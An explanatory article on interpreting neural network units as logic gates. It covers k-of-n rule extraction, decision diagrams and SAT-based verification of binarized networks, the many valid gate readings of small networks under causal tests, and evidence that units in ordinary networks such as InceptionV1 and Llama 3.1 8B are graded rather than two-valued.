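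A constant σ would help gate readings by fixing the cut-off, since −bσ would no longer vary. However, Baroni and colleagues did not try to read units as gates, and GPT-2's units have real-valued inputs and graded outputs. Baroni and colleagues also advise caution in using the new models as substitutes for the originals, because the internals are similar but not identical. A gate found in a model without LayerNorm would need checking in the original, where the cut-off still changes with every token.

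## How can a trained unit be written out as an exact logical rule?

A unit with two-valued inputs and fixed batch statistics computes one Boolean function, and anyone with its weights and threshold can write that function out exactly. For a unit with 300 inputs, the truth table has about 10⁹⁰ rows, too many to list, but a single sentence may describe the same function completely.

### Filling in the truth table

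The most direct method is to run the unit on every combination of its inputs and record the outputs in a table. A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, so a fan-in of 10 gives 1,024 rows, which a computer can fill in immediately. The hidden layers in the 2019 networks have average fan-ins from 5 to 14, which give 32 to 16,384 rows. The method is impractical for units with several hundred inputs.

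Even with a short table, the reader still has to find the pattern. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 on inputs A, B and C, each 0 or 1. The unit is true when the weighted sum is at least 0.52.

| A | B | C | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | true |
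| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | true |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | true |

Shi and colleagues describe this as "C is false and A or B is true, or all three are true". A shorter equivalent is "at least two of A, B and NOT C are true", so the unit is a 2-of-3 gate despite its uneven weights.

### Stating a k-of-n rule

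There is a way to find this rule without the table. Since C is 0 or 1, −1.05 · C equals 1.05 · (NOT C) − 1.05. Moving the constant to the other side, the unit is true when

1.15 · A + 0.95 · B + 1.05 · (NOT C) ≥ 1.57

All the weights are now positive. A unit in this form is exactly a k-of-n gate if its k smallest weights add up to at least the cut-off and its k − 1 largest do not. Here k is 2, because the two smallest weights add up to 2.00, which reaches the cut-off, and the largest alone is 1.15, which does not. The test needs only two sums for each k, so it works for hundreds of inputs. A unit that fails for every k, such as the earlier one with weights 2, 1 and 1 and a cut-off of 1.5, is not a k-of-n gate.

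Units in binarized networks always pass unless they are constant, because all their weights have the same magnitude. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Towell and Shavlik (1993) gave an early answer in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, where they changed the unit until a simple rule fitted it. They translated a set of written rules about a subject into a network, trained it on examples and then read out the corrected rules. Their method assumes that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1.

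The existing methods searched each unit for sets of inputs whose weights were together enough to exceed the cut-off. The number of possible sets doubles with each added input, so in practice these searches had to stop early. Towell and Shavlik's own version, which limited the number of rules, found about 300 for each of two problems from molecular biology. They noticed that the rules in these lists could often be expressed more simply. In one example, inputs B, C and D had equal weights and E had the same weight with a negative sign. The search returned four rules, which together are equivalent to "3 of {B, C, D, not E}".

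Their algorithm, MofN, looks for such rules directly:

1. Group the inputs with similar weights, merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight.
3. Delete groups that cannot affect the output, or that never mattered for a training example.
4. Retrain the cut-offs while holding the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule with a threshold.
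6. Simplify the rule where possible.

For instance, suppose a unit has weights 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and a cut-off of 3. The algorithm groups the first three weights, which average 2, and the last two. The two small weights add at most 0.2, so they never change whether a total of 0, 2, 4 or 6 exceeds the cut-off. The algorithm therefore deletes them, leaving the rule "at least 2 of the first 3 inputs are on", which is also exact for the original weights.

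If there were twenty small weights of 0.1 instead of two, their inputs could together add 2.0 and turn a false output into a true one. The algorithm would still delete these weights if no training example depended on them, and the rule would then be wrong for some inputs. Towell and Shavlik say that step 5 re-expresses the network exactly, but the earlier steps have already changed the network. They attribute most errors in extracted rules to the combined effect of small weights that the rules leave out. They report that their rules were still nearly as accurate as the trained networks on both problems.

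*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) applied k-of-n rules to modern image classifiers. These networks have graded outputs, so the method first picks a cut-off for each value to make it true or false. It ranks a unit's inputs by the magnitude of their weights, then tries every k for the strongest input, the strongest two, and so on. Each rule's score combines its error with a penalty for complexity. For one unit in the first layer of a Fashion-MNIST network, the best rule was a 5-of-13 gate. A mild penalty reduced it to 3-of-4, with 1.7 times the error, and a heavy one to a single input, with 5.2 times the error.

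In the final layer, rules chosen with a complexity penalty agreed with the network on 98.7% to 99.9% of test examples across three collections of images. (If an output counts as true for one image in ten, a rule that always returns false already agrees on 90%.) In the inner layers, however, often no rule was both simple and accurate. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think the cause is the same as in the example with twenty small weights, because many inputs each seemed too weak to include in a rule but together had a large effect.

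### Listing the minimal sufficient inputs

A rule can also be written as a list of minimal sufficient sets. Each is a set of input values that guarantees a true output whatever the other inputs are, but no longer does so if any value is removed. The unit with weights 2, 1 and 1 has two such sets, "A" and "B and C". Every unit has a complete list of these sets, even if it is not a k-of-n gate.

Baaj and Prade work out the list for binarized units, which are true when enough inputs match the signs of their weights. Their example has weights +1, +1, −1 and +1 and is true when the sum is at least 0, which takes two matches out of four. This gives six minimal rules:

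- inputs 1 and 2 are true
- input 1 is true and input 3 is false
- inputs 1 and 4 are true
- input 2 is true and input 3 is false
- inputs 2 and 4 are true
- input 3 is false and input 4 is true

The list explains individual outputs. If inputs 1 and 3 are true and the others false, only input 1 matches, so the sum is −2 and the unit is false. Switching input 2 to true satisfies the first rule and makes the unit true. In general, the smallest number of inputs that must change to make a unit true is the required number of matches minus the current number.

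The same unit has a shorter list for its false output, because any three mismatches make the output false and there are only four ways to choose three of its four inputs.

A k-of-n gate has one minimal rule for every choice of k inputs out of n. An AND of 100 inputs has one rule and an OR has 100, but a gate that needs 50 matches out of 100 has about 10²⁹. An exact list of those rules would be impractical, since printing it at a billion rules per second would take about three trillion years. The same function can be written in one line as "at least 50 of these 100 inputs match their signs".

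Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure complexity as the logarithm of this list's length, which is k times the number of rules. By that measure, no gate on 100 inputs is more complex than 50-of-100. That score is less harsh than it seems for a rule that fits in a sentence. The sentence is short only because it leaves the 100 inputs and their signs to a separate table, and a reader still cannot tell which combinations occur or which inputs usually decide the outcome.

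### Compiling a unit into a decision diagram

A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one input at a time and ends at true or false. Branches merge when the rest of the decision is the same, which keeps the chart small. For a k-of-n gate, the rest of the decision depends only on how many inputs have matched so far and how many remain. The chart therefore needs k(n − k + 1) tests, and any one example passes through at most n of them.

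| Gate | Truth-table rows | Minimal rules | Questions in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 of 10 | 1,024 | 252 | 30 |
| 10 of 20 | about 1 million | 184,756 | 110 |
| 3 of 100 | about 10³⁰ | 161,700 | 294 |
| 50 of 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 10²⁹ | 2,550 |

Unequal weights make the diagram larger because it must track a running sum instead of a count. For n inputs with arbitrary decimal weights, Shi and colleagues give a worst case of about 2^(n/2) questions, which is more than 10³⁸ for 256 inputs. They note that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that is fast for every unit is unlikely to exist. If the weights and threshold are whole numbers, only a limited number of sums are possible, and the diagram's size is at most proportional to n times W, where W is the sum of the magnitudes of the weights and threshold.

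Any unit can be put in this form by rounding its parameters to a fixed number of decimal places and multiplying them by a power of ten. Shi and colleagues tried this on single units trained to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 in 16 × 16-pixel black-and-white images (256 inputs). Accuracy averaged 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. Each further digit multiplied the size of the diagram, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding extended the method from dozens of inputs to hundreds, but the resulting diagram is exact only for the rounded unit.

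The same group also compiled whole networks. They used an exact method, without rounding, to turn each unit into a small circuit. They then connected the circuits as in the network and converted the result into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact relative of the flow chart. The networks were small, with two convolution layers and a single output unit to tell two digits apart. Shi and colleagues trained them with smooth activations, then replaced those with step functions.

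For a network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy, the diagram had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. That is too large for a person to read as a rule, but a computer can quickly answer questions about it, such as which pixels are enough to fix the network's output. For one image of a 0, three white pixels were enough to make the network return "0" however the other 253 were set. Shi and colleagues used this to draw an image that looks like a 1 but that the network classifies as a 0.

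They also compared two networks trained to distinguish 1 from 2, which differed only in their random starting values. The diagrams let them calculate how many pixels must change to reverse the answer, averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Pixel changes needed, average over all images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
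| Pixel changes needed, average over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

Almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ images are random noise, so the average over test images is more relevant in practice. By that average, the difference between the networks is smaller but still substantial, and it would be hard to guess from the accuracy figures.

Later papers extend the approach. *BDD4BNN* (2021) uses decision diagrams to analyze binarized networks quantitatively, and *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) presents another way to build a single unit's diagram.

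### Turning a network into constraints for a solver

A satisfiability (SAT) solver is a program that takes a list of logical conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that none exist. It does not need a complete diagram of the network, so it can handle larger networks. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) showed how to translate a binarized network exactly into such conditions in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*.

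Their running example is a unit with ±1 inputs A and B, weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. Its batch normalization has μ = −0.1, σ = 2, γ = 0.12 and β = 0.1. The translation takes four steps:

1. Fold the bias and batch normalization into one threshold. The unit is true when A − B is at least −1.27.
2. Round the threshold up to the next whole number, −1.
3. Replace ±1 by true and false. A − B can be −2, 0 or 2, so the condition becomes "at least one of A and NOT B is true".
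4. Break the counting into simple logical conditions.

The unit in the example is thus an OR gate with one negated input. The fourth step matters for larger gates. It introduces a new variable r(i, j), which is true when at least j of the first i matches are present, and links these variables by the rule

r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) OR (match i AND r(i − 1, j − 1))

In words, at least j inputs have matched so far if at least j had matched before the current input, or if at least j − 1 had and the current input matches. The unit's output is r(n, k). For a 50-of-100 gate, this encoding needs up to 5,000 such variables. It avoids the 10²⁹ separate rules by keeping the same running count as the decision diagram.

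When γ is negative, Narodytska and colleagues mention only a change in the rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, also reverse the comparison, which is necessary when batch normalization is folded into the threshold.

To test whether small changes to an image can alter its classification, a researcher adds the conditions that each pixel stays within a given distance of its original value and that the predicted class is wrong. The solver can then find an image that fools the network or prove that no such image exists. It can also check whether two networks ever give different outputs, or test a proposed gate reading by searching for an input on which the rule and the unit disagree.

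*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies the computational complexity of such checks. It notes that networks with step activations and weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1 can be translated efficiently into Boolean circuits, and vice versa. In the worst case, checking a rule for a whole network of this kind is therefore as hard as checking it for an arbitrary circuit.

Narodytska and colleagues tested a network with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 units, which classified 95.7% of MNIST digits correctly. The translation produced about 5 million conditions per image. When each pixel could change by at most one grey level, the solver settled 180 of 200 images within the 300-second limit, averaging 77 seconds for each image it settled. On a harder version with photographs behind the digits, it settled 191 images and proved 138 of them safe from such changes. With changes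 of up to five levels, it settled 104 and proved only 3 safe.

Jia and Rinard modified a solver to handle "at least k of n" as a single condition, with a counter for the inputs already known, instead of breaking it into many smaller conditions. The modified solver was more than a hundred times faster than the original.

Jia and Rinard also changed the training, using one method that removed connections evenly across the layers and another that penalized high thresholds. The table shows the effect of the penalty on a network with four convolution layers and three fully connected ones. They measured solving times on 40 test images, with a limit of one hour per image.

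| Data | Threshold penalty | Mean threshold | Mean solving time | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.9% |
| MNIST | strongest | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | strongest | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.2% |

Without the penalty, 65% of the MNIST images reached the time limit, so the true average is higher than 2,443 seconds. The speedup came with little loss of accuracy on digits but a loss of about a third of the correct answers on CIFAR-10. Because these times are from 2020, the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

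Low thresholds should also make the units easier to read, since a 3-of-100 gate has 161,700 minimal rules, compared with about 10²⁹ for a 50-of-100 gate. Jia and Rinard wanted fast proofs and did not write out any units, so it is not known whether their networks became easier to understand.

A solver is better for large networks when a single example can answer the question, such as whether the network misclassifies some nearby image. Questions that involve counting, such as how many pixels must change on average, usually require a diagram or a similar structure, as Shi and colleagues explain.

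### From one exact unit to a network

Exact rules for single units combine into an exact description of a network. Baaj and Prade show this by giving each unit's output two names, one for true and one for false, and writing the next layer's rules in terms of those names. No error builds up from layer to layer, as it does with approximate rules. To avoid that buildup, Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave each layer the network's actual values instead of the outputs of the previous layer's rules.

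The combined description is still hard to understand. A rule in the second layer might be "at least 2 of units 4, 17, 30 and 52", which is exact, but a reader can't interpret it without knowing what those four units mean. Replacing each unit with its own rule puts the description in terms of pixels but makes it much longer. If the four units are 5-of-10 gates over separate pixels, each has 252 minimal rules. Each of the six pairs of units then gives 252 × 252 combinations, for a total of 381,024 for one second-layer unit.

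Towell and Shavlik's units had meanings from the start because they stood for terms in the original written rules. The method assumes that training mostly preserves those meanings, and Towell and Shavlik found that it usually did. A network trained from random weights has no such labels, so someone has to work out what each hidden unit responds to. The exact rule helps only if its inputs are understandable, which is true of pixels fed to the first layer but generally not of hidden units fed to later layers.

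Some facts about a network can be established without knowing which patterns its filters detect. In the network that distinguished 0 from 1, Shi and colleagues found a block of pixels near the middle of the image that had no effect on any answer. They traced these pixels to one filter in the second layer and found that the output unit did not depend on it.

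## Is there only one correct gate reading of a trained network?

A trained network usually has many correct gate readings. A unit with a two-valued output needs only one cut between true and false, but most trained units have graded outputs, and the reader has to decide which outputs count as true. Different decisions can give different gates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for gate readings in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network with six hidden units, trained to compute XOR, had more than 45,000 readings that met the usual criteria.

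### One unit, several gates

A ReLU unit with weights of 1 on inputs A and B and no bias outputs 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if outputs above 0.5 count as true, and an AND gate if only outputs above 1.5 do. Only the threshold differs between these readings. High means true in both, so this is different from the relabelling in De Morgan's law.

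In a network, the choices for different units have to fit together. The following small network, which is not from the paper, computes XOR:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(2A + 2B − 1)

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| True inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each hidden unit can be read as OR or as AND. They cannot both be OR, because then one true input and two true inputs would give the same pair of labels, although y differs. They cannot both be AND either, since "none" and "one" would then look the same. That leaves two readings:

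- h₁ is OR, h₂ is AND, and the output is "h₁ and not h₂"
- h₁ is AND, h₂ is OR, and the output is "h₂ and not h₁"

Both readings give the correct output for every input, but they disagree about what each hidden unit computes.

### Two ways to search for a reading

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as an algorithm plus the place in the network where it runs. Researchers can look for either one first.

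The first approach starts with a search for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that contains at least one path from the inputs to the output. A circuit is perfect if it still gives the right output for every input after everything else is deleted. The next step is to try to read each of the circuit's units as a gate, using a mapping that labels some activations true and others false. The mapping is consistent if running the network one step and labelling the result always gives the same answer as labelling the inputs to that step and applying the gate. Both readings of the small network above are consistent.

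In the second approach, researchers start with a formula, such as "A or B, and not both", and look for units that could hold its intermediate values. They test each candidate by intervention:

1. Run the network on one input, called the source, and record the unit's activation.
2. Run it on a second input, called the base, but overwrite the unit with the recorded activation.
3. Make the corresponding replacement in the formula.
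4. Compare the two outputs.

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all source and base pairs for which the outputs agree.

This test distinguishes the two readings above. Suppose nothing is true in the base input and only A is true in the source input. Overwriting h₁ changes it from 0 to 1 while h₂ stays at 0, so y becomes 3, which counts as true. On the first reading, the OR becomes true and the AND stays false, so the formula also gives true. On the second reading, h₁ is an AND, which is false for both inputs, so overwriting it changes nothing and the formula gives false. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, the first reading agrees with the network every time, whichever hidden unit we overwrite, while the second agrees in only 6.

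### Counting the readings

The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues use as their main example has two hidden layers of three units each. Their search found 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of 535.8 consistent gate readings, or about 45,500 readings in total. This total is an undercount because the search assigned each gate to a single unit and ignored gates spread over several units.

They also tried the algorithm-first approach on this network with two candidate formulas. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings (mappings with an IIA of 100%, counting only the broadest version of each), with at least one for each formula. The network therefore passed the causal test for two different algorithms, and for at least one of them in many different places.

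They then trained many more networks, each on a single two-input gate, and varied the number of units in each hidden layer. The table gives the median number of readings per network.

| Units per hidden layer | Circuit-first readings | Algorithm-first mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks in which the search found no valid reading. No network had exactly one circuit-first reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. For the larger networks, the circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. Such growth is unsurprising, since independent choices multiply. Ten units with two possible cuts each would allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, before counting any choice of circuit.

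A network that has to do more should allow fewer alternative readings. To test this, Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute between one and six gates at once, with a separate output for each. The number of readings per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but did not change significantly after that. This gives some reason to expect that networks that do many things have fewer readings, but not that they have only one.

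Training networks to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms but did not reduce the number of circuit-first readings. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate also had multiple readings, so a valid reading is not evidence that training produced it.

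The largest test used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It has two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of 3 units and a single output. Méloux and colleagues ran the images through the wide layers and searched only the small layers after them, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be combined with the complete wide layers, so the whole network has at least as many valid circuits. They reported no gate readings for this network, and some of the 3,209 circuits may differ by only a connection or two.

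### How different are the readings?

Méloux and colleagues excluded readings that only swap 0 and 1. In the circuit-first search, higher activations always mean 1, so the counts do not include an OR relabelled as a NOR. However, an example in their appendix shows that other near-duplicates remain.

The example is one circuit from another XOR network, with 24 listed readings. In some of them, a NAND and a NOR in the first layer feed a unit in the second layer. With the same cut, this second-layer unit is listed both as "not the first input", where the first input is the NAND, and as the NOR of its two inputs. These two gates differ only when the NAND is false and the NOR is true, which never happens because any inputs that make the NOR true also make the NAND true.

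Merging gates that agree on every combination that can occur reduces the 24 readings to 6. These six differ in their cuts, which is the same kind of ambiguity as in the small network above. Either first-layer unit can be the NAND, with the other as the NOR, and each arrangement allows three choices of cuts in the second layer.

The algorithm-first results for this network shrink too. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four passed the causal test, with 12 mappings between them. The first two are:

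- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- NOT ((A AND B) OR (A NOR B))

By De Morgan's law these are the same formula with its intermediate values relabelled, and the mappings place those values in the same units. The other two formulas form a similar pair, so the 12 mappings reduce to 6. Some of these differ only in which of two units holds "A or B", because the network computes it twice.

The published totals therefore overstate how many substantially different explanations exist. We cannot say by how much, because the two reductions above come from a single network. But removing the duplicates left more than one reading in both cases, and a count of 910,000 could shrink a great deal and still leave many.

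### Does a causal test settle the matter?

A strict causal test can rule out some readings, as IIA did for one of the two readings of the small network. How many it rules out depends on what researchers allow as an intermediate value.

*Paper Spotlight*, a 2025 blog post about the work of Méloux and colleagues, gives an example with three hidden units. Their activation function is so steep that their outputs are almost exactly 0 or 1, so the choice of cut is not the problem. The units compute h₁ = A, h₂ = B and h₃ = A AND B, and the output is true when

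h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ > 0.5

We can group the terms on the left as (h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃). The first bracket is "A and not B", the second is "B and not A", and the output unit is an OR of the two. Alternatively, we can add 1 to both sides and write

(1 − h₃) + (h₁ + h₂ − h₃) > 1.5

Now the brackets are A NAND B and A OR B, and the same output unit is an AND.

Both groupings use h₃ twice, so neither qualifies if each intermediate value must have its own units, as in the search by Méloux and colleagues. But if a researcher is allowed to recombine the activations into new variables first, both pass with an IIA of 100%, because the output depends only on the sum of the two brackets.

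Researchers have good reason to recombine a network's variables when interpreting it, since networks often spread information over many units. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a network implements an algorithm when interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm, a relation called causal abstraction. Their example is a ReLU network that implements three XNOR gates, two that each check whether a pair of inputs is equal and a third that checks whether the two results are equal. They also show that recombining variables can turn this circuit into one where an intermediate variable holds the final answer and the output only copies it. They warn that looser limits on the mapping between network and algorithm may admit too many claims about what a system represents.

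Without limits on the mapping, the test excludes almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof's other main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

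Their experiments also matched algorithms to networks that could not do the task at all, using flexible non-linear mappings trained to maximize agreement between network and algorithm. On a task with the same structure as the XNOR circuit, untrained networks reached an IIA of over 80%. Untrained language models reached 100% on a task that requires completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier, so the match cannot describe a skill the models had learned.

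The mapping itself accounted for much of the IIA, which was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the mapping's training data. Testing a reading on new inputs is therefore a useful safeguard. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear mappings, which only form weighted sums of activations, followed the model's performance more closely during training.

But linear mappings can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with two unrelated directions in its activations. Activations along one direction separate the inputs by a property, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. Pushing activations along the other changes the output, for example from "is" to "are". A linear mapping can combine the two, so that swapping the property changes the verb, even though the network never connects them in normal use.

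Sutter and colleagues found a variable in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that does not seem necessary for addition, though a researcher could easily take it for a real mechanism. The model adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Using a nearly rotational linear mapping, they located a "carry the one" variable in two dimensions of its activations, and swapping this variable changed the tens digit as the addition algorithm predicts. When they deleted both dimensions, accuracy was still 98.8%, although they acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the loss. A good reading should therefore pass a deletion test as well as an interchange test.

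### Does it matter if there are several?

One reply is that an explanation only has to support prediction and control. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks could work the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also favours judging explanations by their use. *Paper Spotlight* adds that a reading can reveal that a network has learned the wrong lesson even if other readings are possible.

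We find this persuasive for readings that agree about everything a user might do with the network. The two readings of the small network predict its outputs equally well, but someone who plans to alter h₁ needs the first, because the second predicts the effect wrongly in 10 of the 16 cases. Gates that differ only on combinations absent from the test data pose a similar risk. In the 24-reading example the missing combination was logically impossible, but in a larger network it might just be rare, and the gates would then give different predictions when it occurred.

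Those who want a single explanation can add criteria for choosing one, but Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one reading in their experiments. They think it more promising to require that an explanation account for the whole state of the network and give causal reasons for anything it leaves out. They also suggest combining several criteria, as neuroscientists do.

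*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes much of the difficulty with causal methods to overdetermination, where several parts of a network are each enough to produce the same behaviour. It recommends more targeted interventions and a comparison with the same network given random weights. The comparison seems essential for gate readings, because researchers have easily found readings of untrained networks.

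A binarized network leaves no choice of cut, but you can still group its units differently, as in the three-unit example, or choose between two units that compute the same gate.

A further objection is that networks with a handful of units may be a poor guide to models with billions of parameters. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. So far it has persisted in small language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports 28 cases in which changing 12 selected units reversed a model's preferred answer. In 17 of them, changing either of two non-overlapping subsets of those units was enough to reverse it.

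## Do units in ordinary trained networks behave like gates?

Mostly they do not. A gate reading of a single unit is useful only if four conditions hold:

- **Two-valued inputs.** The unit's inputs are nearly always at one of two levels, so "true" and "false" describe them well.
- **A two-valued output.** The output is also close to one of two levels, so little is lost by ignoring its exact size.
- **Few inputs that matter.** A person can read the rule and check it.
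- **One meaning per unit.** The unit does one job in the network, so its rule belongs to one explanation.

Binarized networks are designed to meet the first two conditions, but most networks are not designed to meet any. The first two conditions are linked because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

### Two-valued inputs do not force a digital solution

Binary addition seems well suited to logic gates, since its inputs and outputs are all bits. The blog post *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a network trained to add two 8-bit numbers. The network takes the 16 bits as −1 or 1 and returns the 8 bits of the sum, ignoring overflow. The author expected to find a digital adder, in which XOR, AND and OR gates add one pair of bits at a time and pass a carry to the next pair.

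The smallest networks that learned perfect solutions worked differently. They had layers of 12, 10 and 8 units, with 422 parameters in all. In the first layer, a unit's weights double from one bit to the next, and matching bits of the two numbers mostly have similar weights, so the unit's total is roughly proportional to the sum of the two numbers, or of part of their digits. Digital-to-analogue converters, which turn digital recordings into a voltage for a loudspeaker, use the same doubling pattern in their resistors.

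As the sum increased, the outputs of these units rose and fell smoothly like sine waves. Three of them had periods of 4, 8 and 32, which are also periods at which binary digits repeat. For example, when counting upwards, the digit worth 4 is 0 for four numbers and 1 for the next four, so it repeats every 8 numbers. A wave with a period of 8 can follow that digit of the sum. The later layers combined the waves and flattened their peaks until the final outputs were close to −1 or 1.

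If someone still called a positive output true, an ideal unit with a period of 8 would compute "the digit worth 4 in the sum is 1". This is a Boolean function of the lowest three bits of each number, so its truth table has 2⁶ = 64 rows. The reading would be correct, but it would make the unit seem more complicated than it is. A circuit of ordinary gates needs two carries to find this digit, whereas the unit adds six weighted bits and responds to the position of the total in a cycle. The function isn't a threshold function either, because the three-bit numbers sum to between 0 and 14, and the digit is 1 for sums of 4 to 7 and 12 to 14.

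The design of the network favoured this solution. Its first layer used a custom activation function that rises and falls, so a single unit could compute XOR. Several times during training, the author also rounded weights that were close to simple values such as 0.5. A sine activation led to much the same solution, but a ReLU unit cannot produce a wave by itself. The example therefore shows that a network can solve a purely digital task by analogue means, but it gives little idea of how often ordinary networks do so. On other small problems, the author had seen units act as logic gates.

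### Graded outputs

Image classifiers provide the best-known examples of gate-like units in ordinary networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the units of InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and the weights between them. It reports circuits that implement AND, OR or XOR over features such as parts of animals and vehicles.

*Zoom In* describes a unit in a middle layer that detects cars by combining evidence of windows in the upper part of its receptive field with evidence of wheels in the lower part. This resembles an AND gate, which stays off when only the wheels are present. But a ReLU unit that adds up evidence might respond weakly to wheels alone and strongly to both. The paper describes how the weights are arranged but doesn't report testing whether one part alone switches the unit on.

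In the OR-like example, the network has separate detectors for dog heads facing left and right, followed by units that respond to either, all over three layers. Because the two sets of detectors inhibit each other, Olah and colleagues note that the circuit has "some XOR like properties". To decide between OR and XOR, we would need to know how the final units respond when both kinds of head appear in the same place, and such images are probably rare.

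Olah and colleagues checked their label for a dog-head unit by generating an image that strongly activates the unit and by looking at the ImageNet photographs that do the same. A stronger test would be to edit the circuit's weights and see whether the effects match their account. They left that test for a later article.

They checked a family of curve detectors much more thoroughly, with seven kinds of evidence:

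1. Images generated to activate a detector contain curves.
2. The photographs that activate it most contain curves at the expected angle.
3. Artificial drawings of curves activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
4. When a photograph is rotated, the response passes from one detector to the next.
5. The incoming weights can be read as a method for finding curves.
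6. Later units use the detectors to build circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. Units whose weights the researchers set by hand, following this method, behave much like the originals.

These checks are strong evidence that the units detect curves, though Olah and colleagues do not rule out that other things occasionally activate them. The checks also show that the outputs are graded. Photographs that activate a detector moderately tend to contain imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle, and the response fades gradually as the image is rotated. Reading the output as only "curve" or "no curve" would discard how well the curve matches, which later units may use.

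One could test directly how much these gradations matter by replacing every unit's output in an ordinary trained network with one of two values and measuring the loss of accuracy. Searches found no such experiment on a full-sized image classifier or language model. Shi and colleagues replaced smooth activations with step functions after training, but only in small networks trained to distinguish two digits. The binarized networks in *FINN* were nearly as accurate on MNIST as ordinary ones, but their outputs were already two-valued during training.

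In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) convert outputs to true and false for a different purpose, to label units automatically. They treat a unit as on wherever its output exceeds a cut-off, chosen for each unit so that this happens at 0.5% of all positions in a large set of images. People had already marked where objects, textures, colours and other concepts appear in these images. A unit's score for a concept is the area where the unit is on and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. Bau and colleagues count the unit as a detector if its best score is above 0.04.

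A score of 0.04 is a low bar for a logical rule, because a unit and a concept that cover equally large areas can reach it by sharing only about 8% of each area. Human judgments were more favourable. In the last convolution layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, people could agree on a description for 194 of 256 units, and they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for those units. A label can therefore fairly describe what activates a unit most strongly but poorly predict when the unit is on.

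Many language models depart even further from two-valued outputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated units. Each unit computes two weighted sums, applies an activation function called SiLU to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other. SiLU is similar to ReLU, but it is smooth and gives small negative outputs for negative sums. The product can be positive or negative and of any size.

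The multiplication lets such a unit compute functions that a single threshold unit cannot. Suppose its two sums are the inputs A and B, each −1 or 1.

| A | B | SiLU(A) | Output, SiLU(A) × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.27 | 0.27 |

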